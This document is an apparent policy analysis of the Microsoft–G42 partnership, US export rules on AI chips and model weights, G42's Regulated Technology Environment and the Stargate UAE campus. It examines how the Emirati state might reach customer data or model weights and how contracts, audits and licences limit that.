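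Nearly all of this was about China. McCaul and Moolenaar mentioned G42's activity in "digital surveillance", and a committee aide told reporters about G42 staff's past connections to DarkMatter, an Emirati cybersecurity firm that Reuters had investigated for espionage. But the assessment requested in their letter would have covered the Chinese Communist Party, the Chinese military and the risk of technology reaching China. They didn't ask what the Emirati government could get from a company chaired by its own national security adviser.

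Microsoft replied that it was working closely with the US government and that national security would remain a principal priority (Alper and Bing, 2024, *US lawmakers raise worries about China in Microsoft deal*). In November 2025 it added that, while drafting the agreement, it had consulted members and staff of both parties in both houses of Congress and had changed the text in response.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the lawmakers. Their complaint was mostly about the executive branch, and they acknowledged "numerous productive conversations with Microsoft" in their letter. But Microsoft hasn't said which terms it changed, so outsiders can't judge whether the changes were important. The July letter suggests that two committee chairmen still found the protections too weak three months after the companies signed.

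Some of the second phase has since happened by other routes. *Advanced AI chips cleared for export to UAE under Microsoft deal* (Axios, December 2024) reported that Washington had licensed the export of advanced chips to a facility in the UAE that Microsoft would run. The licence required Microsoft to keep out staff from countries under an American arms embargo, including China. According to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access*, Smith described Microsoft's next approval, in 2025, as a "first step" that could lead to chips for Emirati companies such as G42. The Commerce Department authorised exports to G42 itself in November 2025.

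Less is known about the weights. In its November 2025 account of its work in the UAE, Microsoft doesn't mention a second phase or any transfer of weights to G42, but it does mention OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on its chips there. Most likely, valuable weights have arrived in the country but remain under Microsoft's control. That is much safer than giving G42 a copy, but it would mean that there are already weights in the UAE worth taking by the state, even without a second phase.

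### If an Emirati authority orders G42 to break a term

Suppose a European bank's office in Dubai buys Microsoft's AI services through Core42, and Core42's administrators can open the office's chat logs. An Emirati security agency then orders Core42 to copy the logs and tell nobody. Obeying the order might break G42's promises on data protection and surveillance.

Microsoft could not respond to an order from the state until it learned of it. The known terms don't require G42 to notify Microsoft of such an order, and a secret order would presumably forbid G42 from doing so. Microsoft has the right to audit G42, and it runs Azure, so it should have its own records of who opened which files. But an administrator opening a customer's files can look like routine technical support. If Core42 moved copies of the files to its own servers, the auditors would then depend on Core42's records.

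If Microsoft did discover the breach, it could impose a financial penalty, though the size of the penalties isn't public. A large fine might well stop G42 from selling computing time to a Chinese company, because the sale is only worth making if it brings in more than the fine. But a state that wants a customer's files doesn't need to profit from them, and it could quietly compensate G42 for the fine.

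If G42 refused to pay, Microsoft could take the case to arbitration in London, where private arbitrators would decide it instead of a court. Microsoft told Reuters that it would therefore not have to rely on the Emirati legal system, and that it could seize assets in many countries if G42 lost. That is plausible, since most countries have joined a 1958 convention that requires their courts to enforce foreign arbitration awards. G42's status as a private company should also help, because courts are usually reluctant to seize a foreign state's property.

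Even with a judgment against G42, Microsoft could seize only what G42 owns, and many of G42's most valuable assets are data centres in the UAE. MGX and Sheikh Tahnoon's other companies are separate businesses, so Microsoft couldn't normally claim their assets. Because G42's Chinese investments ended up with Lunate, Microsoft would also have some reason to worry that valuable assets might be moved out of G42 before it could claim them.

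G42's best defence would be that it had no choice. Many contracts excuse a company that can't perform because of a government's action, but the known terms don't show whether this one does. They also don't show which country's law governs the contract, and the choice of London for arbitration doesn't settle that. If English law governs, G42 might have a defence even without a clause excusing it. In a 1920 case, Ralli Brothers, the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a promise to pay more freight in Barcelona than Spanish law allowed. English courts have generally followed the same principle since, and G42 could argue that Emirati law made it illegal to withhold the logs from the agency.

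Microsoft would have a good reply, because such excuses usually cover only events outside a company's control. The national security adviser is also G42's chairman, so if he gave the order, the arbitrators might accept that he can't create an excuse for his own company. But Microsoft would have to prove that he gave it, probably without access to Emirati government files.

The state could avoid this argument by having the chairman make an informal request instead of issuing an order. G42 would then be more clearly in breach, because an informal request is a much weaker excuse than a court order or a decree. But it would also be less likely to get caught, because the request might leave no document.

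A secret request might be known only to a manager at Core42, the technician who copied the logs and the person who made the request. American intelligence might detect it, as it detected some of G42's Chinese connections in 2023. But the UAE is an important intelligence partner of the United States, and American officials might decide not to quarrel with it over a European bank's chat logs. This contract would not oblige them to tell Microsoft.

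Even with proof, Microsoft might prefer to settle privately, because a public case would alarm its other customers in the UAE and anger a government that buys its services. Arbitration also often takes more than a year, and damages can't undo what the agency has learned. They also can't undo the theft of model weights, which could cause a loss far greater than any penalty in the contract.

### What the board seat adds

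A director can see things that an auditor of Azure accounts would miss. Boards normally review budgets, large contracts, acquisitions and senior appointments, and directors can question managers about them. Smith would have a fair chance of noticing a new Chinese supplier or a big contract with a security ministry. If G42 refused to show Microsoft's auditors something, he could also ask why.

A request for one customer's files probably wouldn't reach him, because it could go straight to the managers of Core42 or Khazna and wouldn't need a budget or a board resolution.

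Microsoft would find it harder to block a decision at G42 than to learn of it. Smith has one board seat, and Microsoft hasn't announced any veto. Alper and Bing listed the ruling family among G42's shareholders, and Lim described Sheikh Tahnoon as the controlling shareholder. If Lim is right, Microsoft and Silver Lake together couldn't outvote him. Microsoft may have a veto over matters such as selling the company or issuing new shares, which large investors often negotiate, but such a veto wouldn't apply to a request from the security services.

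The seat could even make it harder for Smith to speak up. Directors usually have a duty to keep their company's secrets, so he may not be free to tell Microsoft or Washington everything he learns at G42. If he learned of a secret state order, revealing it might also put Microsoft's almost 1,000 staff in the UAE at legal risk. He could resign in protest, which would attract a lot of attention after his public support for the partnership, even if he couldn't give his reasons.

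Azure is probably Microsoft's strongest source of leverage over G42. G42 agreed to move its essential systems there, so a suspension would hurt it within hours, and Microsoft could presumably impose one without winning a board vote or waiting for arbitrators. But G42 companies also use Azure to provide services to the Abu Dhabi government and the country's largest bank, and Microsoft might have to cut off those services as well.

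## What do American export rules require of G42?

The US government can pressure G42 without relying on Microsoft's contract. G42 needs chips designed by Nvidia and other American companies, and the Commerce Department decides who may have them. Until July 2026, the department approved chips for G42 through individual licences, to which it could attach security conditions. It then put G42 on a list of companies that can receive chips without a licence, until 6 April 2027.

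Most of the rules that still apply are meant to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the chips or renting time on them. BIS has published no current rule that specifically restricts American developers from keeping model weights in the UAE.

### How a licence applies inside a foreign data centre

American export law still applies after technology has left the United States. The Commerce Department can require a licence to send American technology from one foreign country to another, or to transfer it within a single country, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit office. If G42 imported a server and then sold it to another company in Abu Dhabi, it might need American permission for the sale.

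An exporter applying for a licence has to identify who will receive the chips and who will use them. BIS can refuse the application, approve it, or approve it with conditions. These may cover how the buyer runs its data centre, as the staff restrictions in Microsoft's 2024 licence did. A company that breaks the conditions can face civil or criminal penalties, but G42 probably has more to fear from losing future shipments, because AI chips become outdated within a few years and G42 needs a steady supply.

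BIS also has an export control officer in the UAE. BIS said in the Federal Register that it works closely with Emirati authorities to monitor trade in sensitive American technology. That arrangement makes sense for catching smugglers, whom both governments say they want to stop, but an officer investigating the Emirati government could expect much less local help.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require licences for advanced chips sent to the UAE, and decided on applications case by case. In November of that year it also began to require a licence for chips going to any company headquartered in China or Macau, wherever the company planned to use them. A Chinese company therefore can't avoid the requirement by opening an office in Dubai. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026)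 confirmed that this requirement still applied.

The Biden administration tried to replace this system in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies would have been able to buy chips almost freely, while arms-embargoed countries such as China would have been barred from buying them. Most other countries, including the UAE, would have faced caps on chip imports. They could have imported more if their data-centre companies met strict security and reporting standards, or if their governments reached an understanding with Washington, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

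The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also introduced the first American export controls on model weights, which applied to the most powerful closed models, those whose developers don't publish their weights. It exempted models trained with no more than 10^26 calculations and models weaker than the best model with published weights. The controls also covered some weights produced abroad, so a developer couldn't necessarily avoid them by training a model in Abu Dhabi.

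Companies based in the United States could still have moved their own weights to most countries under an exception. But BIS planned to require "stringent security conditions" wherever developers stored the most advanced American weights abroad, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. OpenAI could probably have put its models in Abu Dhabi if it protected them to an American standard, which could have made theft harder for Emirati insiders as well as Chinese spies.

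Companies never had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. In May 2025, two days before the main deadline, Commerce announced it would withdraw the rule, calling the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told his staff not to enforce it, according to Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*.

The rule stayed in the official code for another 18 months. After Senator Elizabeth Warren asked for a ruling, GAO concluded in May 2026 that Commerce should have submitted to Congress its decision not to enforce the rule. GAO's conclusion didn't bring the controls back into use, and BIS formally rescinded them in November 2026.

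### The May 2025 framework and the first chips for G42

Older controls on chip exports to some Middle Eastern countries stayed in force after the United States withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, as Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* explains, so G42 still needed licences. In the same month, the American and Emirati governments agreed to cooperate on AI and semiconductors. The UAE would get American chips and, in return, protect the technology and invest in the United States.

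In October 2025 the US Commerce Department approved chips for Oracle and other American companies in the UAE while G42 was still negotiating, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks*. G42 argued that it had built its security controls "specifically to meet and exceed license conditions" and to protect against diversion of the chips.

The following month, the Commerce Department allowed G42 to buy computing power equivalent to up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors if it and its partners met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", Times of AI reported. The department hasn't published the licence, so outsiders can't tell exactly what G42 has to report, or whether anyone checks the reports independently. Xiao promised that G42 would match in the United States whatever it built in the UAE, according to Dubai Eye's *G42 receives US approval for advanced AI chip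 exports*.

After U.S. and Emirati officials met in March 2026, the State Department reaffirmed "continued UAE access to U.S.-origin AI chips, with demonstrable security compliance" (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)). Because the framework is between governments, an Emirati promise to leave developers' models and customer data alone would fit better there than in Microsoft's contract. Public descriptions of the framework mention chips, export controls and investment, but no such promise.

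### The Regulated Technology Environment

G42 keeps its American chips within the Regulated Technology Environment (RTE). In February 2026 it announced plans for more controls, called the Assurance Compute Framework. That spring, the State Department said that the RTE was "already operational" but that G42 and its American partners were still "exploring" one of the main additions, a shared system for monitoring the chips.

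The table separates the controls G42 described as part of the RTE from those it said it intended to add. The last column lists who each control seems best suited to stop.

| Control | What G42 does or plans to do | Status | Mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access limits | Restrict who can enter the site or log in | Running | Intruders and unauthorised staff |
| Staff screening | Check people before authorising them | Running | Chinese agents and other disloyal staff |
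| Monitoring and logging | Record activity continuously | Running | Staff or customers who break the rules |
| Separation | Keep regulated computing apart from other systems | Running | Unapproved users on G42's other systems |
| Location checks | Verify where chips are and who has physical control of them | Announced | Smugglers |
| Common operating picture | Give a continuous view of the chips' location, control and authorised use | Still exploratory in spring 2026 | Diversion to Chinese or other excluded users |
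| Cryptographic tracking | Track the use of computing across clusters | Announced | Customers who hide their identity or purpose |

G42 hasn't named an outside auditor for any of these controls. It plans "structured engagement channels" with regulators, and the November 2025 approval required some form of reporting, presumably to BIS. Microsoft's right to audit G42 may not cover all of the RTE. No findings have become public from the independent audit that Sheikh Tahnoon accepted in 2023.

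The RTE incorporates controls aligned with the principles of NIST SP 800-53, a detailed and well-respected catalogue of security measures that American federal agencies use. A company can align its controls with the catalogue without outside certification, so the claim is weaker than it may sound.

#### Access and screening

Access limits depend on who decides which people to authorise, which at G42 is presumably the company itself, subject to any conditions from BIS. If G42 gave an Emirati official a pass and a login, the system would treat the official as an authorised user. A developer would be much better protected if nobody could reach its machines without its approval and G42 couldn't override a refusal.

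Screening has a similar weakness. A check for links to Beijing wouldn't exclude someone with links to Abu Dhabi, and many employees of an Emirati company will be loyal to the Emirati state. Employers often need government records for background checks, so the Emirati security services may be able to influence who gets the most sensitive jobs.

#### Logging and separation

Logs could help protect against the host state, depending on who keeps them. If the servers sent a copy of every log entry directly to an American developer, G42 couldn't easily hide that an administrator had opened a customer's files. If G42 kept the only copy, its managers could alter or withhold it. G42 hasn't said publicly which arrangement it uses.

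Keeping regulated chips separate from other systems makes it harder for an unapproved customer to reach them through a less secure part of G42's network. It can also limit what a technician from another part of the company can see. But the technicians who run the separate system still have access to it, and a state that wanted its data would go to them.

#### Location checks and tracking

The planned location checks would help the US government confirm that chips haven't left Abu Dhabi. They wouldn't detect someone copying a model's weights, which doesn't require moving a chip.

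Tracking how customers use computing power could reveal more. Training a large model requires many chips for weeks, so a Chinese company doing it under another name would have trouble hiding it. But copying weights or chat logs takes very little computing and probably wouldn't stand out.

G42 said it would use "token-level tracking" but didn't explain what that meant. A token is usually a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. G42 might only count tokens to measure how much each customer uses a model, or it might record the text itself, which would create another copy of customers' private conversations that the state could request. Developers should find out which G42 plans to do before they agree to the system.

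Jacob Helberg, an American under secretary of state, said G42's approach could be "unprecedented" in the confidence it gave American policymakers, according to Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*. It might be unprecedented as a way of tracking chips, but a developer worried about the Emirati state would still want someone other than G42 to control the logs and passes.

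### The July 2026 rule

BIS sorts countries into groups that determine which goods exporters can send them without an individual licence. On 10 July 2026, it removed the UAE from two groups associated with chemical, biological and missile risks and added it to Country Group A:5, which mainly contains close American allies.

Exporters can normally send certain sensitive goods to a country in that group without a licence under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization, if they meet its conditions. For the UAE, BIS limited the exception to recipients on an approved list, as Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* explains. BIS also created a separate approval on that list for advanced AI chips.

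| Approved recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence? | Strategic Trade Authorization? | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the Ministry of Defence and armed forces | Yes | Yes | None given |
| G42, including G42 Cloud Technology, and Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None given |

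Exporters still have to check who will use the chips. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) advise their clients in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that the company receiving the chips and every end user must be on the list, even if the buyer isn't. This should prevent G42 from simply ordering chips for an unapproved company.

BIS didn't list Khazna, G42's data-centre company. It included all subsidiaries of the eight American companies but didn't do the same for G42, so Khazna may need a licence to receive chips for its own use. Khazna can still be part of a developer's supply chain, because it can provide the building and power for Microsoft's or OpenAI's chips.

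Anthropic isn't on the list either, although Microsoft offers Anthropic's models from its data centres in the UAE. The list determines who can receive the chips and doesn't stop an approved company from running another developer's models on them.

#### Fewer conditions for G42

The new approval may have weakened Washington's influence over G42's security. Under the November 2025 licence, G42 had to meet security and reporting requirements to receive its chips. BIS attached no such requirements to G42's place on the new list, and didn't mention the RTE in the published rule. G42 welcomed the decision and promised "rigorous safeguards", but gave no details.

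G42 may have made private commitments to Commerce, and the conditions on its earlier chips presumably still apply. It also has a strong reason to keep the RTE running, because its approval will expire automatically on 6 April 2027, 270 days after the rule took effect, unless BIS extends it. BIS said that if G42 and Core42 hadn't become American companies by then, they would have to apply to stay on the list. Egan and colleagues give the expiry date as 10 April, but the published text gives 6 April.

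The Commerce secretary has 30 days to decide on such an application, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. That is very little time to inspect several large data centres from scratch, so the officials would probably rely heavily on existing records and checks. An independent audit before April would give them much better evidence.

BIS expected the rule to reduce licence applications by only about 50 a year. Those applications could still involve a very large number of chips, since a single licence can cover tens of thousands.

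#### Chips for the Emirati state

The approval of government agencies to buy chips also makes stolen model weights more useful. A state that copied a leading model would need powerful chips to run it, particularly if many officials used it at once. BIS could ask what an Emirati agency planned to do with those chips when they required a licence, but the Ministry of Defence can now buy them without applying for one.

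The agencies have ordinary reasons to want chips, such as running Arabic-language services or analysing satellite images. Using a stolen model also wouldn't necessarily require a new data centre, since the state might find enough computing power elsewhere. But the rule removes one obstacle to using a copied model in secret, and BIS didn't publish anything to replace that obstacle.

### The restrictions that remain

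Companies on the approved list are still subject to Part 744, which restricts exports based on who will use American technology and for what. An exporter can still need a licence if it knows that a buyer plans to use chips to train AI models for certain purposes, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. Reed Smith's *BIS plans to rescind Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule* discusses a May 2025 BIS warning about such training. Part 744 also contains the Entity List, so G42 can't pass chips to a listed company such as Huawei without permission.

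BIS has relaxed some missile-related restrictions in Part 744 for the UAE. Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status* notes that American companies can now support certain missile and drone projects there without a licence. The change matters little to an AI developer, but it shows how far Washington now treats the Emirati armed forces as a partner.

The most important restriction for G42's cloud business is the November 2026 rule on renting computing power to Chinese companies. The AI Diffusion Rule would have restricted such rentals indirectly, by presuming that some cloud services for Chinese developers would lead to an illegal export of model weights. Withdrawing that rule appeared to reopen the rental loophole, according to National Law Review's *Throwing Away Toaster*.

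BIS now restricts the computing itself, requiring a licence once a data centre provides Chinese and other excluded companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which came out in 2022. GB300s are much faster, so about 1% of the chips approved for G42 in November 2025 would exceed the limit.

The rule also covers later changes in a data centre's business. Morrison Foerster explains that G42 would need a licence if it imported chips for Emirati customers and then provided that much computing to a Chinese company. BIS counts linked data centres together, which should stop an operator from avoiding the limit by splitting one customer's work between several buildings.

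The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) also requires data centres to investigate whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control their customers. It exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that suggest products in an online shop, so a company like ByteDance might be able to rent chips for some of its business without a licence.

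BIS threatened governments as well as companies. It may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status. Washington could therefore take away the UAE's new privileges if Emirati officials ignored Chinese access to G42's chips. BIS made no similar threat against host states that take an American developer's data or weights for themselves.

### Could a developer put its weights in the UAE without asking?

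OpenAI could probably send its model weights to Abu Dhabi. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the only export classification specifically for AI model weights when it rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. OpenAI doesn't need to be on the chip list to send its weights there, and the published rules don't require it to meet a particular security standard in Abu Dhabi.

BIS may have privately restricted which models Microsoft or another company can run in the UAE. It could do this by sending the company a letter saying that it needs a licence, or by attaching private conditions to a chip licence. General restrictions also still apply to unpublished American technology. This probably includes unpublished model weights, so a developer couldn't knowingly send them to Huawei without a licence.

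If a manager at G42 copied an American model and gave it to Huawei, the transfer would very likely break American export law. Giving the same copy to the Ministry of Defence in Abu Dhabi might well be theft of a trade secret, but it probably wouldn't break any export rule that BIS has published.

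## Who builds, owns and runs Stargate UAE?

Stargate UAE is OpenAI's first large data-centre project outside the United States. The companies behind it have described their roles only in broad terms and haven't said who will own the chips, who will run the network, or which of OpenAI's models will be on site.

### The plan of May 2025

On 15 May 2025 Donald Trump and the Emirati president, Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi. The campus would cover 10 square miles and have 5 gigawatts of data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would build it, and several American companies would help to operate it. The industry measures data centres by how much electricity they can use. One gigawatt is about as much as 700,000 homes use, according to SiliconANGLE (2025).

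A week later G42 and five foreign companies announced Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster within the campus. According to their announcement on Mohamed bin Zayed's website, *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (2025), G42 would build the cluster, and OpenAI and Oracle would operate it. Nvidia would supply its GB300 systems, and Cisco would provide networking and security. SoftBank, a Japanese investor in OpenAI's American Stargate project, also joined, but the announcement didn't describe its role in Abu Dhabi.

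Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is the developer. Its chief executive, Hassan Al Naqbi, said in October 2025 that the cluster had five phases and that he hoped to finish it within three years, according to The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025). Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which draws on satellite images and company statements, gives a median estimate of January 2028 for completion. To finish the cluster, Khazna would need eight more buildings the size of the first two, and Epoch AI saw no clear sign of them in its latest image, from November 2025.

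When the companies announced the project, they had settled only the first 200 megawatts, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025). The campus has room for other tenants. By October 2025, G42 was in advanced talks about the campus with Google, Microsoft and three chip companies (AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm), according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025).

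### Finished buildings, but no announced service

Nagraj reported the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts complete in December 2026. According to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, the buildings are now entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and other systems, and Khazna is preparing for the next phase.

The 200-megawatt figure is how much power the buildings can supply to computers. There is no public count of the chips installed in them, and nobody has announced that OpenAI's models are running there. Epoch AI still listed the site's computing power as zero on 23 November. But satellite images can't show whether a building contains chips, and Epoch AI's latest image was a year old by then.

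The partners expected the first 200 megawatts to start operating in 2026. Commissioning is only now beginning, so they will probably miss that date for at least some of the capacity. OpenAI can presumably serve its Emirati customers from other data centres in the meantime. It signed its contract with Abu Dhabi's state oil company in November, before these buildings were ready.

### Who owns and operates each layer

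Stargate UAE depends on several layers of infrastructure, which may have different owners. The table marks where no public document names the owner or operator.

| Layer | Owner | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| Land | Not public | G42 is developing the campus |
| Power | Not public | Not public |
| Buildings | Probably G42, through Khazna | Not public, though Khazna normally runs its own buildings |
| Chips | Not public, but probably G42 | OpenAI and Oracle |
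| Network | Not public | Not public, though Cisco supplies equipment and security |
| Cloud software | Probably Oracle | Probably Oracle |
| Models | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Customer accounts | Not public | OpenAI, with G42 involved in at least one contract |

#### Land and power

The campus is to use nuclear, solar and gas power, but the partners haven't said who will own the site's dedicated supply. At full capacity it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). No government could treat a project of that size as an ordinary electricity customer, so in a shortage Emirati officials would probably decide how much power it got.

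#### Buildings and technicians

G42 is paying for the buildings, so it presumably owns them through Khazna. It isn't clear whether OpenAI and Oracle will lease entire buildings or rent computing power from G42. A company that leases a building can often install its own locks and hire its own guards, while one that rents computing power usually has to accept the owner's.

The word "operate" is also vague. The partners haven't said how OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work, or whether either will employ the technicians on site. Hardware fails often in a cluster this large, so staff will regularly have to replace it. OpenAI's engineers could control the software from California while Khazna's staff handled the servers.

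#### Chips

Epoch AI thinks G42 "likely" owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. That seems a reasonable guess, but Epoch AI also says that reported export agreements suggest "G42 and/or Oracle" can acquire 100,000 top Nvidia chips a year, so Oracle could own some or all of them.

G42's first approval, in November 2025, covered 35,000 chips, enough to fill only about a third of the two buildings. Epoch AI expects the buildings to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100s, or roughly 100,000 GB300s. SiliconANGLE relayed a Reuters estimate of about 100,000 chips for the whole data centre, but that number fits the first 200 megawatts much better than the full gigawatt. The remaining chips for the two buildings could come from Oracle, or from purchases that G42 has made without a licence since July 2026.

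#### Network and cloud software

Cisco promised "zero-trust" security, in which the network checks every user and device each time they connect instead of trusting whatever is already inside the building. This should make it harder for a technician to plug in a laptop and reach other machines. But the partners haven't said who will decide which users and devices the network accepts.

Oracle will probably provide the software that manages the servers. Larry Ellison, its chairman, said that Stargate combined Oracle's cloud with "nation-scale sovereign infrastructure". Cloud companies sometimes use "sovereign" to mean only that data stays in the country, and sometimes to mean that a local organisation controls the system. Ellison didn't explain which he meant, though the difference would matter to a foreign bank using the cluster.

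#### Models and customers

OpenAI owns its models, and many of its Emirati customers are close to the state. By November 2026 the company had signed agreements with the Abu Dhabi government, sovereign investment institutions and energy companies, according to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026). Regional funds were also reportedly discussing whether to join a $20 billion to $30 billion OpenAI financing round.

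The public will use OpenAI's services too. OpenAI said in *Introducing Stargate UAE* that the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide". It didn't say whether residents' conversations would pass through the Abu Dhabi cluster.

The National (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Sheikh Tahnoon, G42's chairman, "a great supporter of OpenAI" and "a dear personal friend". A good relationship may help OpenAI get problems fixed quickly, but it could also make it awkward for the company to demand protections against him.

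### How many chips are for G42?

The May 2025 deal between the US and UAE governments reportedly allowed the UAE to import up to 500,000 AI chips a year. G42 was to get roughly 20% of them, according to a July 2025 Wall Street Journal story that a reader quoted on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. That would be about 100,000 chips a year for G42, with the other 400,000 presumably going to American companies. The story also said the Commerce Department didn't plan to approve G42's share for the time being, but the department approved some chips for the company four months later.

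This split applies to the whole country, so it doesn't determine who owns the chips in Stargate UAE. G42 could use its share there and rent the computing power to OpenAI. Or Oracle could fill the buildings with its own chips while G42 used its share for Core42's cloud customers.

The U.S. Department of Commerce said that the campus's computing power was "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Hyperscalers are companies, such as Microsoft and Google, that run very large clouds. The wording might also let Core42 sell computing on the campus, if Washington approved it as a provider. Restricting who may use the computing power doesn't determine who owns or maintains the machines.

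### Training models or only running them?

The partners have described Stargate UAE mostly as a place to run AI models. In their launch announcement, they promised "low latency inferencing", meaning quick answers from trained models. The Commerce Department said American companies could serve people within 2,000 miles of the UAE, an area with nearly half the world's population.

Being closer to users saves only a little time, though, and a chatbot often takes several seconds to write an answer anyway. Cheap power, Emirati money and a shortage of computing capacity elsewhere would be better reasons to build a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, and they apply as much to training models as to running them.

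None of the partners has ruled out training. GB300 chips can both train and run models, and 100,000 of them would be enough to train a very capable model. OpenAI could start by running models there and later use spare chips for training. Training would bring more valuable material to the site, such as unfinished models and some of the code and data that OpenAI uses to make them.

Even if OpenAI uses Abu Dhabi only to run models, it will have to keep copies of their weights there. It hasn't said which models these will be. Ellison's promise of "the world's most advanced AI models" suggests OpenAI's best ones, but he doesn't speak for the company. OpenAI could keep its newest models in the United States and send the hardest questions there, while running older or smaller models in Abu Dhabi. Those would be less damaging to lose. But customers who pay for the best models may also insist that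 their data stay in the UAE, and OpenAI would then have to keep those models' weights there.

### What OpenAI and the two governments have promised

OpenAI described its purpose as "safe, secure, and broadly beneficial" AI and said it had developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government. It didn't describe any security measures for the site or say who could enter the server halls. It may have agreed on detailed protections privately, since companies rarely publish their security plans. But it could tell customers whether G42's staff can reach its servers, or whether an outside auditor checks them, without helping an attacker much.

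The US government has concentrated on diversion. The US Department of Commerce said that the UAE would take "stringent measures" against it and ensure "controlled access to technology". The two governments would also tighten checks on customers' identities.

The Emirati side made the most specific promises. The UAE's ambassador to Washington said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) that the RTE would involve regular audits, "third-party validations" and "active oversight by both nations' governments". He added that American companies' involvement would help protect the technology from "diversion or unauthorized access".

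Outside audits would be better than G42 checking itself, if the auditors report to someone outside the UAE. Oversight by both governments is less reassuring to a developer worried about host-state access, because it gives Emirati officials a legitimate reason to inspect the site's security. An inspector may learn where the weights are and who has access to which parts of the site.

Al Otaiba's statement may also leave a gap. He said the RTE would apply to "approved UAE organizations" that acquire American technology. If Oracle owns the chips, it isn't clear that the same audits would cover them. Oracle might have stricter controls, by choice or because its licences require them, but customers can't tell from the ambassador's statement.

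### How the war with Iran changed the plan

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026. Iran retaliated by firing missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces, and in March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and another in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times.

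In April Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target. A map in the video purportedly showed the site, above the words "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two sources told Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had also targeted.

Emirati officials began to review their plans soon after the attacks started. Six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, told Reuters about the review. Four said the campus would now probably become a network of data centres across the country. Three said the new design included air defences, such as drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Two said officials were considering putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, in facilities inside mountains. The UAE's mountains are mostly in the north and north-east,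 far from the original campus.

None of this was final. Reuters couldn't determine how close officials were to a new plan, or how it would affect costs and completion dates. Stan's (2026) headline, *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, makes the change sound settled, but the article gives the same warning. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under "continuous review", which doesn't rule out a major redesign.

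The first phase was due to stay at its existing site, with some changes to protect it from air attack. Khazna finished its two buildings there about three months later. The company is about to deliver a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, another emirate, so it has some experience of building elsewhere in the country. No public evidence shows that the Ajman site is part of Stargate UAE.

### What the new plan means for host-state access

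OpenAI has good reason to want Emirati air defences near its servers, because it can't protect them from missiles itself. The air defence crews wouldn't need to enter the buildings, but the armed forces would probably control the surrounding area and could decide who may approach it and when. During an attack, they might also order everyone out. A company would find it hard to refuse such an order, or to verify later that nobody had gone in while its staff were away.

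Mountain facilities could help keep the state away from commercial customers. If the military moved its data there, its technicians and security officers would have less reason to visit the buildings that OpenAI uses. But many ordinary government agencies may still use the same cluster as private companies. Their security officers might ask to inspect it, or insist that only people with Emirati security clearance work on the agencies' systems. Some of those people could then work a few metres from a foreign bank's data.

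Spreading the project across the country would also make it harder to supervise. OpenAI and Oracle would need people they trust at every site, and outside auditors would have more buildings to visit, some of them underground. If the Emirati military used part of a site, it might not let American auditors see the whole site.

Staffing could become even harder if the fighting resumed. OpenAI and Oracle might evacuate their foreign employees, as companies often do in a war, and leave G42's technicians and Emirati soldiers with the servers.

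## How does a partner like G42 change a developer's exposure?

Any state can send police into a data centre on its territory, whether or not a local partner owns it. G42 mainly gives the Emirati state a way in that the developer is less likely to notice. G42's employees already work in and around the buildings, and its software already monitors some customers' accounts, so the state could ask those employees for help without serving a warrant or breaking in.

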